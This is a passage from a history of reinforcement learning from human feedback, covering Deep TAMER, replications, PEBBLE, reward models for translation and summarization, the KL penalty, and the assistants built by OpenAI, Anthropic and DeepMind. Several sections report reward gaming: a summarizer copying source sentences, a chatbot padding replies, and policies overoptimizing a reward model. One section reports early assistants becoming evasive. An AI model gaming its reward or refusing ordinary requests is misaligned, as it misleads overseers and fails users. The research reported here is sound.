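Sadigh and colleagues' paper is also concurrent work. The conference was only a month after DeepMind's post, and the paper had already gone through review, so the post came too late to shape it. Christiano and colleagues did not cite the paper. Both groups aimed to learn a reward from the same type of feedback, but Sadigh and colleagues focused on asking better questions, while the OpenAI–DeepMind team focused on training large networks on the answers.

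In September, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) added neural networks to TAMER, which learns from a trainer's live signals of approval and disapproval. The researchers tested it on Atari Bowling, where ordinary deep reinforcement learning does badly even after days of training. Because a trainer's signal arrives late, often only after the pins have fallen, the algorithm applies it to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. It also stores each signal and trains on it repeatedly. To reduce what the agent has to learn from people, the researchers first trained part of the network, without human feedback, to compress the game's images into 100 numbers.

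Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 signals. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and an expert player's after 15. Six of the nine agents finished with higher scores than their trainers. The original TAMER, which used a simple linear model, learned nothing useful from the same images.

Warnell and colleagues noted that the OpenAI–DeepMind system needs a simulator running while the person gives feedback, which a real robot may not have. It also needs around 10 million steps of practice during that time, compared with a few thousand for Deep TAMER. Both points are fair, although Deep TAMER's image compression also relied on simulated play beforehand. The two systems' results can't be compared directly because Bowling was not among the seven games that Christiano and colleagues used. Deep TAMER also picks the action it predicts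 will please the trainer most at that moment. This suits Bowling, where a few well-timed moves settle each throw, but may suit longer tasks less well.

Deep TAMER cites the June paper, but it is a follow-up to TAMER. Peter Stone is an author of both, and Deep TAMER takes its type of feedback and its way of choosing actions from TAMER. Its new loss compares the trainer's signal with the prediction for each recent action separately, whereas TAMER's loss compares the signal with a weighted sum of those predictions.

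### Rebuilding the system

OpenAI released a code package called RL-Teacher on August 3, 2017, seven weeks after DeepMind's post, and announced it in *Gathering human feedback* (2017). The package contained a reward predictor, example agents and a web page for comparing clips. OpenAI said it had under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. The instructions in *rl-teacher* cover only the simulated robots. Max Harms added Atari support in a separate extension, but he had also written substantial parts of the original package, so the extension hardly counts as a match by an outsider.

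Matthew Rahtz provided a better test by rebuilding the system as a side project, which he described in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He had allowed three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took eight. Getting the code to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

The worst bug delayed him by a couple of months. The game's images went into both the policy and the reward predictor, and he had forgotten to rescale the pixel values for the predictor. The predictor still predicted preferences accurately, so nothing looked obviously wrong. He found the cause only after wondering why the system worked so much better when he fed it the differences between successive frames, which cancel out the background.

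Another bug involved dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. His predictor should have switched off the same parts for both clips in a pair, but it did not. When he fixed this, training stopped working altogether. Near the end he reran a setup that had once succeeded, and it worked only one time in three.

Rahtz spent about $850 on computing, but he estimated that a single run of Pong cost around $5, so most of the money went to finding out what worked. The first team's figure of $25 per run also leaves out that cost.

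His code page, *learning from human preferences*, lists three successes. He trained one agent to move a dot to the center of a square and another to play Pong, both with a program answering the questions. He trained a third to keep level with other cars in Enduro, using his own judgments. He left out the ensemble, the allowance for random answers and the gradual reduction in the rate of questions, and he chose the questions at random, which seemed to work better in early tests. He used OpenAI's implementation of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

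This partial replication confirms that the central loop works outside the original laboratories and that some of the refinements are unnecessary, at least in easy environments. It does not test the robotics results, the backflip or most of the Atari scores. Cody Wild reworked the code in spring 2020 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Rahtz and Wild's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a code page named after the paper.

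### Getting more from each answer

Most early extensions were meant to reduce the number of questions people had to answer. In 2018 a team that included Leike, Legg and Amodei from the original paper added human demonstrations to the preferences. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues combined the same two sources for robots in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), a follow-up from Sadigh's new group at Stanford. They called learning from preferences alone "very inefficient". In 2020 Cao, Wong and Lin tried rankings finer than a choice between two clips.

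COACH's two successors share an author, Michael Littman, with the original paper. Two years after the original, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to use a neural network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Then Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can perform poorly under three plausible kinds of feedback, including the advantage signal it assumes, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

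The most thorough reworking of the OpenAI–DeepMind method came from Berkeley in June 2021. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) aimed to waste less experience. Its agent stores everything it has done and keeps learning from it, and the system recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward predictor changes. Before asking any questions, the agent also spends some time exploring, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This makes the first questions more informative, because a person comparing two clips of random twitching can tell the system very little.

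On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the real reward using 1,400 comparisons judged by a program. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Christiano and colleagues' method with the newer PPO algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 comparisons it fell short of PPO trained on the real reward. This looks worse than the original result with 700 comparisons, but the tasks were different, and researchers proposing a rival method have less reason to make the old one perform well.

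PEBBLE also taught the one-legged robot a backflip, with 50 comparisons instead of 900. The researchers again judged the flips themselves, and there is no common score for the two results, so the eighteenfold reduction is only a rough guide. It is also unclear how much such reductions matter. Lee and colleagues started from the premise that human feedback is very expensive, whereas Christiano and colleagues had found that labels were already about as cheap as computing. The premise is more plausible for a task that needs an expert judge than for one that anyone can assess at minimum wage.

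In November, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) published a fairer comparison in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated judges that make human-like errors. One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, another gives more weight to the end of a clip, and another chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula. This time the researchers tuned both methods separately for each task and gave both the initial exploration. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, but wrong answers often hurt both methods badly, so earlier tests with error-free programs as judges had probably overstated how well both methods worked.

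Choosing questions by disagreement seems to help mainly when the task is hard. Christiano and colleagues had mixed results with it, and Rahtz did better with random questions. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing uncertain pairs helped a four-legged robot but made no difference on simpler tasks. B-Pref confirmed the benefit for the four-legged robot.

### The lags

Three related methods appeared within months of the OpenAI–DeepMind paper, but none matched the whole system. COACH came five months before the paper, Sadigh and colleagues' method one month after, and Deep TAMER about three months after. An outsider's partial replication did not appear until 2018. Cao, Wong and Lin's extension came three years after the original paper, and PEBBLE came four years after it.

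Difficulty explains little of the four-year delay, which more likely reflects how few groups wanted to train simulated robots this way. The code was public after seven weeks, and one person rebuilt the core of the system in his spare time. The two laboratories best placed to compete with each other had done the work together, and the paper's conference version listed one co-author, Tom Brown, at a third, Google Brain.

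## Who brought learned human preferences to language models?

Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips, but the same approach works for text. In 2018 and 2019, groups in Heidelberg, in Darmstadt and at OpenAI each trained text generators on a reward learned from human judgments. Only the OpenAI group started from a general-purpose language model. It took a key part of its method from a project on computer-generated music.

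### Learning from ratings of translations

Translation systems normally learn by imitating human translations, which are expensive. A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than a translator can write one. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber) appeared in July 2017, a month after DeepMind's post. It called translation a "natural candidate" for reinforcement learning from human feedback and did not cite Christiano and colleagues.

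Nguyen and colleagues used simulated ratings instead of people, as their title indicates. They started from BLEU, which scores a translation by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. They then rounded the score to a few levels (like a star rating), added random noise, or shifted it to imitate harsh and generous raters. With undistorted scores, training improved BLEU on unseen text by 1.8 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese. Noise reduced the gains most, cutting the improvement during training by about 30% at the level the researchers had measured in real ratings.

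Feedback from real customers was harder to learn from. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) had about 148,000 ratings of translated eBay product titles on a five-star scale, but the ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. An indirect signal from how people used a search tool worked better.

A month later, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) came much closer to RLHF in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They recruited students fluent in German and English to judge 800 translations of TED talks. Sixteen gave single translations a rating out of five, and 14 chose between two translations at a time. The researchers trained one reward model to predict the ratings and another, "following Christiano et al.", to predict the choices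 with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then used reinforcement learning to train the translation system on each model's scores.

BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the comparisons. These gains can't all be attributed to the 800 translations, because the reward models also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which supplied about four-fifths of the training batches. The main results include no run with the automatic scores alone, so it is unclear how much the students' judgments added.

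Still, the researchers trained a reward model on human judgments of text, then used reinforcement learning to optimize against it. Unlike later RLHF systems, theirs did not start from a general-purpose pretrained model, so it could only translate. It had no KL penalty, although the researchers limited how much the sampled translations could vary, to keep them close to those the reward model had learned from. They measured success with automatic scores instead of asking people whether the translations had improved.

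### A penalty from computer music

The KL penalty that the Heidelberg system lacked had already appeared in work on computer-generated music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of composition, such as staying in key. To preserve what the network had learned from real songs, they kept a frozen copy as the reference model and subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. RLHF uses the same objective, apart from a constant factor.

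When the researchers trained a network on the rules alone, the frozen copy gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 options would produce. The networks that also used the frozen copy stayed closer to real music. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch, and the new training cut this to almost zero. Listeners also preferred the new melodies. But the researchers wrote the reward formula themselves, so the networks did not learn from human judgments.

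Jaques moved on to chatbots with a mostly different team. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), they collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. They computed a reward from users' reactions, including how positive their messages were, how much they typed and how often they wrote "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions. Without a KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question at every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote plausible, cheerful sentences, and online workers rated it higher than the version without. But it did not beat the model it had started from on rated quality, which the researchers attributed to flaws in their rewards.

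Jaques and colleagues argued that asking people to press a button to express their preferences, as Christiano and colleagues had done, does not scale. OpenAI's team adopted the penalty that Jaques and colleagues had used, but still collected preferences by asking people directly.

### Two papers in September 2019

At the time, researchers often trained summarizers to maximize ROUGE, a score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, showed that ROUGE is poor at identifying the best of several summaries of an article. They replaced it with a learned reward.

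Böhm and colleagues didn't need new labels, because an earlier project had paid crowd workers to rate 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. They turned the ratings into preference pairs and trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, to represent the texts as numbers, and left it unchanged. The reward model's scores correlated at 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.3 or less for ROUGE. A reward model trained directly on the ratings did slightly worse.

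The researchers then used the learned reward to train two existing summarizers. The first builds a summary from sentences in the article. Five readers gave its summaries of 30 articles an average of 2.52 out of 3, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two other systems. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the systems differed in other ways and the researchers had added a bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences.

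For the second summarizer, which picks sentences and then rephrases them, the researchers compared the same basic system trained with each reward. Three readers rated summaries of 20 articles. The version with the learned reward was rated higher on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version on 15%. The sample was small, but the difference in average ratings was statistically significant.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked on a larger scale at OpenAI. They built both the policy and the reward model from GPT-2, a general-purpose language model, in a version with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Labelers hired through the company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, which takes less reading per choice than separate pairs. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

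$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

where $y_b$ is the output that the labeler picked. PPO then trained the policy on two million of its own outputs.

Ziegler and colleagues credited the KL penalty to both of Jaques's papers. In some experiments they chose a target distance from the original model and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to stay near it. For cheerful writing the target was 10 nats (units of KL divergence), so a typical output was about 22,000 times as probable under the new policy as under the original. The penalty was also part of the task, because labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!".

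A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with the penalty reversed too, the text stayed fluent. Labelers had instructions to reject sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the error only after training had finished.

They also gave the exact formula for the best possible policy under the penalty,

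$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the original model. They used it to check PPO on a smaller model with an automatic reward. After the usual two million outputs, the policy was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

Training on 5,000 human choices was enough for the model to learn to continue passages from books cheerfully or with vivid description. Labelers preferred its cheerful text to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive text 86% of the time.

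Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize text using 60,000 human choices. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked an article's first three sentences even better. The model had learned to copy, taking 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles straight from the source. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate and easy to check. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged something other than the quality the model was meant to learn.

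### Were the two papers independent?

Both papers first appeared on arXiv in September 2019. Böhm and colleagues did not cite the OpenAI paper. When Ziegler and colleagues revised the OpenAI paper, they cited Böhm and colleagues' paper as "concurrent work".

The two teams worked in parallel. OpenAI's team had at most a few weeks after Böhm and colleagues' paper appeared, too little time to collect 60,000 labels and run its experiments. Böhm and colleagues' paper lists Yang Gao at Darmstadt, although a footnote notes that he had been at another university since June, which suggests that much of the work was done before the summer. Their method also relied on existing ratings and summarizers, none of which came from OpenAI.

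But the two groups shared more literature than the groups of 2011 had. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI took their approach from the 2017 paper, which three of them (Christiano, Brown and Amodei) had helped write. Böhm and colleagues did not cite that paper, but they cited Kreutzer and colleagues, who had applied its preference formula to translation. Ziegler and colleagues also cited the translation paper, along with two earlier papers by Gao and others at Darmstadt. Both groups were extending a published idea and could follow much of the same literature, but neither copied the other's 2019 result.

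Böhm and colleagues improved the reward for specialized summarizers, whereas Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a single language model to do several tasks. Böhm and colleagues' evaluation gave better evidence that a learned reward improves summaries, because labelers had rewarded OpenAI's model for copying. InstructGPT later used OpenAI's design, with a pretrained model as both policy and reward model.

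### Better labels and larger models

In OpenAI's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues mainly tried to improve the quality of the labels. Updating the reward model during reinforcement learning had made quality control difficult, so they stopped doing this and collected comparisons in large batches. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

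"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" focused on Reddit posts, where copying the opening sentences makes a poor summary. The dataset contained 64,832 comparisons between summaries, and the models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each policy was first trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries, then by PPO with a KL penalty.

Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries even more often, partly because they were longer, but the rate was still about 65% after correcting for length. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

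These results are much stronger than those of 2019, but they don't show that comparisons are the best use of labelers' time. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to have people spend as long writing high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The researchers had also trained the labelers to agree with them, so the labels reflected the researchers' view of quality.

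The paper also measured what happens when a policy is optimized too heavily against the reward model. The researchers trained a series of policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with human summaries. Quality rose at first, but as the policies moved further from the starting model, labelers liked the summaries less even though the predicted quality kept rising. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries. Training on ROUGE had the same problem, and in a separate test, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE than with the learned rewards, so a better reward model delays this failure but does not prevent it.

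*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a paper by translation researchers, objected that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences used in OpenAI's work. This overstates the problem, because both OpenAI papers report how often labelers agreed. But neither fully compares preferences with ratings, and ratings had produced the better reward model in the Heidelberg experiment.

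OpenAI's team had tried ratings out of ten and found that labelers' standards drifted as the policy changed. The Heidelberg students rated a fixed set of translations, so they faced no changing policy, and the researchers could correct for harsh and generous raters. Each finding may therefore be right for its own setting.

### The first outside code

OpenAI published code and some of the labels with the 2019 paper. The code worked only with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and could not collect new labels during training.

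An early outside implementation was *TRL* (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a code library by von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020). According to its documentation, its PPO code "largely follows" the structure in Ziegler and colleagues' paper. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes an example project in which GPT-2 learns to complete movie reviews in a positive tone. Each round of training uses 256 reviews, and the whole process takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

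The reward in the TRL example comes from a sentiment classifier. Ziegler and colleagues had run a similar experiment to test their method before using human labels. The example reproduced the reinforcement learning stage on an easy task, but not the reward model trained on people's choices or the summarization results. A faithful reproduction of OpenAI's code came later.

### The lags

The Heidelberg reward model appeared eleven months after DeepMind's post of June 2017, and OpenAI applied learned human preferences to a general-purpose language model 27 months after the post. Part of the longer delay was because suitable models didn't exist yet, since GPT-2 dates from 2019. OpenAI's paper used the KL penalty almost three years after it was used for melodies and two months after the chatbot paper used it.

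Böhm et al. and Ziegler et al. published within a month of each other. TRL's citation gives only the year 2020, so it appeared between three and fifteen months after Ziegler et al.'s OpenAI paper. TRL's developers could consult OpenAI's code, so this lag is weak evidence of how long the method would have taken to rediscover.

Stiennon and colleagues' paper came a year after Ziegler and colleagues'. Six of its nine authors had worked on the earlier paper, so it was the same team's follow-up rather than a competitor's equivalent work. OpenAI announced InstructGPT sixteen months after the second paper.

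## Why did three laboratories build similar assistants in 2021 and 2022?

Between December 2021 and November 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind made seven announcements about language models for answering questions or following instructions. In six of the seven cases, the developers had trained a reward model on people's choices between responses and used it to improve the answers. The laboratories converged partly because their researchers had read the same papers, partly because some of those researchers had worked together, and partly because all three laboratories had capable *base models*, the pretrained models from which such training starts.

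### Seven announcements in twelve months

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. That year, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined a good assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, a definition that researchers at both other laboratories soon borrowed. Their simplest method was a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. They then trained the model to behave the same way without the prompt, which they called context distillation. They also found that learning from rankings worked better than imitation where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries, but little better where an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that must pass a test. They had not yet trained an assistant with reinforcement learning.

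In the same month, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had taught to use a text-only web browser. The model could run searches, follow links and save quotations to support its answer, so labelers could check the answer without researching the question themselves. The researchers trained it on demonstrations of people browsing, then trained a reward model on labelers' choices between two answers.

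WebGPT tried PPO, but a method called *best-of-n* worked better. The model writes many answers, 64 in this case, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. Labelers preferred these answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with PPO. One likely reason is that a model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites. Best-of-n needs no extra training, but it uses more computation for every answer.

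OpenAI announced InstructGPT on January 27, 2022, and made it the default model in its API. Ouyang and colleagues posted their paper on March 4. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest version to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labelers who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

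Later in March, DeepMind's researchers published work on much the same problem as WebGPT. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a system called GopherCite to back each answer with a quotation from a web page. The software allows only exact text from the page in a quotation, so the model can't make one up. The system can also answer "I don't know" when the reward model gives its best answer a low score. When it declined just under a third of a set of factual questions, raters judged 90% of its remaining answers plausible and supported, up from 80%. But GopherCite did no better than before on a test built around common misconceptions, because a real quotation can support a false claim.

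Anthropic's full assistant followed in April. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the better response, while others tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful one. The second group's data showed the model what to avoid but rarely how to handle a dangerous request well. Early versions became evasive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of ordinary requests during reinforcement learning.

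They also gave the crowdworkers a new version of the assistant roughly every week, so that the reward model could learn from better and better responses. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a model trained partly on these newer comparisons to one trained only on the earliest ones.

In September, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, presented DeepMind's Sparrow. Anthropic had let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. Glaese and colleagues instead wrote 23 specific rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Raters tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time, and the researchers trained a second reward model on the results. To choose among eight candidate responses, Sparrow combines the scores of both models:

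$$R = \frac{e^{p}}{e^{p} + e^{\bar p}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where $p$ is the response's preference score, $\bar p$ is the average preference score, and $q_i$ is the estimated probability that the response follows rule $i$. The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer this response to an average one. The second is a kind of average over the rules, and it is surprisingly forgiving. Suppose that $n$ is 23 and that a response almost certainly breaks one rule ($q_i$ = 0.01) but follows all the others. The second factor falls only to 0.82. If the response also has a preference score one point above average, its total is 0.60, which beats the 0.50 of an average response that follows every rule.

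OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to its launch post, OpenAI used the same method as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. Trainers also chatted with the model and ranked alternative versions of its replies. OpenAI repeated the training with PPO several times.

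| System | Base model | Human labels | Reward model | Algorithm and KL penalty | Headline human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters | About 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons | Same size as the policy | Best-of-64 after imitation; also tried PPO with a KL penalty | Preferred to its human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to top Reddit answers 69% |
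| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, 1.3 to 175 billion | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 | 6 billion | PPO with a KL penalty | 1.3-billion version preferred to 175-billion GPT-3 |
| GopherCite, Menick and colleagues | Gopher, 280 billion | 33,242 rated pairs | 7 billion | A2C with a KL penalty, plus best-of-n | 80% of short answers and 67% of longer ones plausible and supported |
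| Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues | 52 billion | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm | Up to 52 billion | PPO with a very small KL penalty | Preferred to hired writers' responses about 57% of the time |
| Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Choices among several responses, and verdicts on rules | One for preferences and one for rules, both 70 billion | A2C with a KL penalty, plus best-of-8 | 78% of answers with evidence plausible and supported; rules broken in 8% of hostile conversations |
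| ChatGPT, OpenAI | GPT-3.5, size undisclosed | Conversations and rankings, number undisclosed | Size undisclosed | PPO; KL penalty undisclosed | None in the launch post |

The evaluations in the last column are not comparable because the systems did different tasks and were compared against different baselines. For example, beating a hired writer on easy questions is not the same as beating GPT-3 on customers' prompts. Bai and colleagues called many of their writers' prompts "softball questions".

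The three laboratories used different versions of RLHF. DeepMind used advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older and simpler relative of PPO. Anthropic had no separate stage of imitating human-written responses, and its KL penalty was so weak that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary. They multiplied the KL divergence by 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward.

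Reinforcement learning wasn't always part of the best system. WebGPT's headline results came from imitation learning and best-of-64 sampling. GopherCite's best result on short questions also came without reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning helped on longer ones. All of these systems used a reward model trained on people's choices.

### The same papers

Nakano, Ouyang and Bai and their colleagues all wrote that they were following Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper on summarization. Menick and colleagues cited that paper together with the 2017 paper on games and robots and the 2019 paper on GPT-2. None of the teams claimed to have invented learning from preferences, so none of them discovered the basic method independently.

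Published papers can't be the whole explanation, because other companies could read them too. Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3, both from 2022, were also large conversational models whose developers collected human feedback. But as Glaese and colleagues pointed out, neither team collected choices between responses. Both teams asked people to score responses one at a time, and neither used reinforcement learning. LaMDA's developers relied on supervised fine-tuning and on ranking the model's candidate responses.

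LaMDA's developers also wanted an assistant that was both helpful and safe. They had the published papers and a strong base model, which was larger than Anthropic's according to Bai and colleagues, but they chose a method other than RLHF. Two companies are a small sample, but their choices suggest that something besides the papers and a strong base model made RLHF attractive at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

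### The same people

An obvious candidate is staff. Five researchers who had worked on the papers of 2017 and 2019 connect all three laboratories:

| Researcher | 2017 paper on games and robots | 2019 paper on GPT-2 | Assistants of 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | OpenAI | InstructGPT, for work at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Not an author | InstructGPT, as a team leader at OpenAI |
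| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | OpenAI | Both Anthropic papers |
| Tom Brown | Google Brain | OpenAI | Both Anthropic papers |
| Geoffrey Irving | Not an author | OpenAI | GopherCite and Sparrow at DeepMind |

Several researchers besides Amodei and Brown link OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's December 2021 paper has 22 authors, eight of whom were also among the 31 on OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. They included Jared Kaplan, who conceived and led Anthropic's project, and Amanda Askell, who developed its "helpful, honest, and harmless" formula and also co-authored the InstructGPT paper.

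The researchers who had written earlier preference papers were influential more because of their roles than their numbers. According to the list of contributions in Anthropic's April paper, Amodei led the effort to build and test the reinforcement learning infrastructure, and Brown led the engineering. At DeepMind, Irving was one of three people who supervised Sparrow. But people who had written none of the earlier preference papers did much of the hands-on work. Yuntao Bai ran most of Anthropic's RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the training system and implemented PPO.

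Former colleagues could tell a new team that the method was worth trying and roughly how to set it up, but the team still had to get it working on its own models. Bai and colleagues admitted that they did "not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models" and had run into unstable training.

Researchers also shared work with other laboratories before publishing it. Leike and Jeff Wu of OpenAI commented on drafts of both Anthropic papers. Ouyang and colleagues thanked Kaplan and Ben Mann of Anthropic for feedback on their own paper, as well as Matthew Rahtz, who had rebuilt the 2017 system in his spare time. Nakano and colleagues thanked Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the WebGPT project, and Amodei for the idea of tackling factual inaccuracy. DeepMind's Sparrow team thanked Deep Ganguli of Anthropic.

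OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore not working in isolation, and ideas could travel between them before a paper came out. The acknowledgements aren't evidence of copying, since researchers commonly read each other's drafts as a courtesy.

### Good enough base models

The three laboratories used similar methods because they shared papers and people, but that doesn't explain the timing. Several of the people had been working on preferences since 2017, and the method for summaries was public in 2020, but the models had changed by the time the laboratories built their assistants.

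Askell and colleagues wrote that researchers once had a good excuse for not working directly on a general assistant, because no general and highly capable model was available to study. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but only OpenAI had full access to it, so the other two laboratories had to build their own models. DeepMind described its Gopher model in 2021 and published GopherCite in March 2022. Anthropic reported on its 52-billion-parameter model in December 2021 and turned it into a full assistant within about four months.

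Better models also made the training data easier to obtain. Menick and colleagues gave Gopher a few examples in its prompt, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and kept about 5,000 that raters judged good, rather than paying people to write example answers. They noted that this had only recently become possible. Nakano and colleagues relied on GPT-3's existing ability to read a web page and put together an answer, and used demonstrations to teach it the browser's commands.

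Model size also affected whether RLHF looked worthwhile. In Anthropic's tests, RLHF made small models worse at a range of standard language tasks, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did as well as before or better. A laboratory with only small models might have concluded that the method did more harm than good.

The InstructGPT results complicate this, since labelers liked even the 1.3-billion-parameter version, and models of that size existed well before 2021. Perhaps OpenAI could have built a modestly useful assistant earlier, but the small model's success also depended on data from a later project. That project had tens of thousands of prompts, many from people using earlier InstructGPT models, and most of the responses that labelers ranked came from OpenAI's fine-tuned models.

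Once a company had a large base model, the extra training added little to the cost. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had required. That figure leaves out data collection and experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues described the total with both included as a fraction of GPT-3's cost. Three companies had each just spent heavily on a base model, so they all had a good reason to try the method at about the same time.

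### Assistants that the public could not use

All three laboratories had systems that outsiders could not use or study, although early InstructGPT models trained only on demonstrations were available through OpenAI's developer interface from January 2021. ChatGPT's base model finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI, but the company did not release the chatbot to the public until the end of November.

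Anthropic had a working conversational assistant by April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT, and crowdworkers were already using successive versions of it. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. For its next major paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained the initial helpful models with the same process it had used for the April assistant.

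OpenAI was able to build a system like ChatGPT before it released ChatGPT, and Claude's later release does not show that Anthropic needed ChatGPT as an example. Judging by the April paper, Anthropic's research was at most a few months behind OpenAI's and may have been level with it. The companies differed more in what they chose to release.

After ChatGPT's release, outsiders could still tell that two companies both used RLHF, but they could no longer tell how similar the two versions were. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT left out the number of labels and the size of the reward model, both of which Ouyang and colleagues had reported for InstructGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that OpenAI had used RLHF but withheld the model's size, its training data and the details of the training method, citing competition and safety.

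### How much of the convergence was independent?

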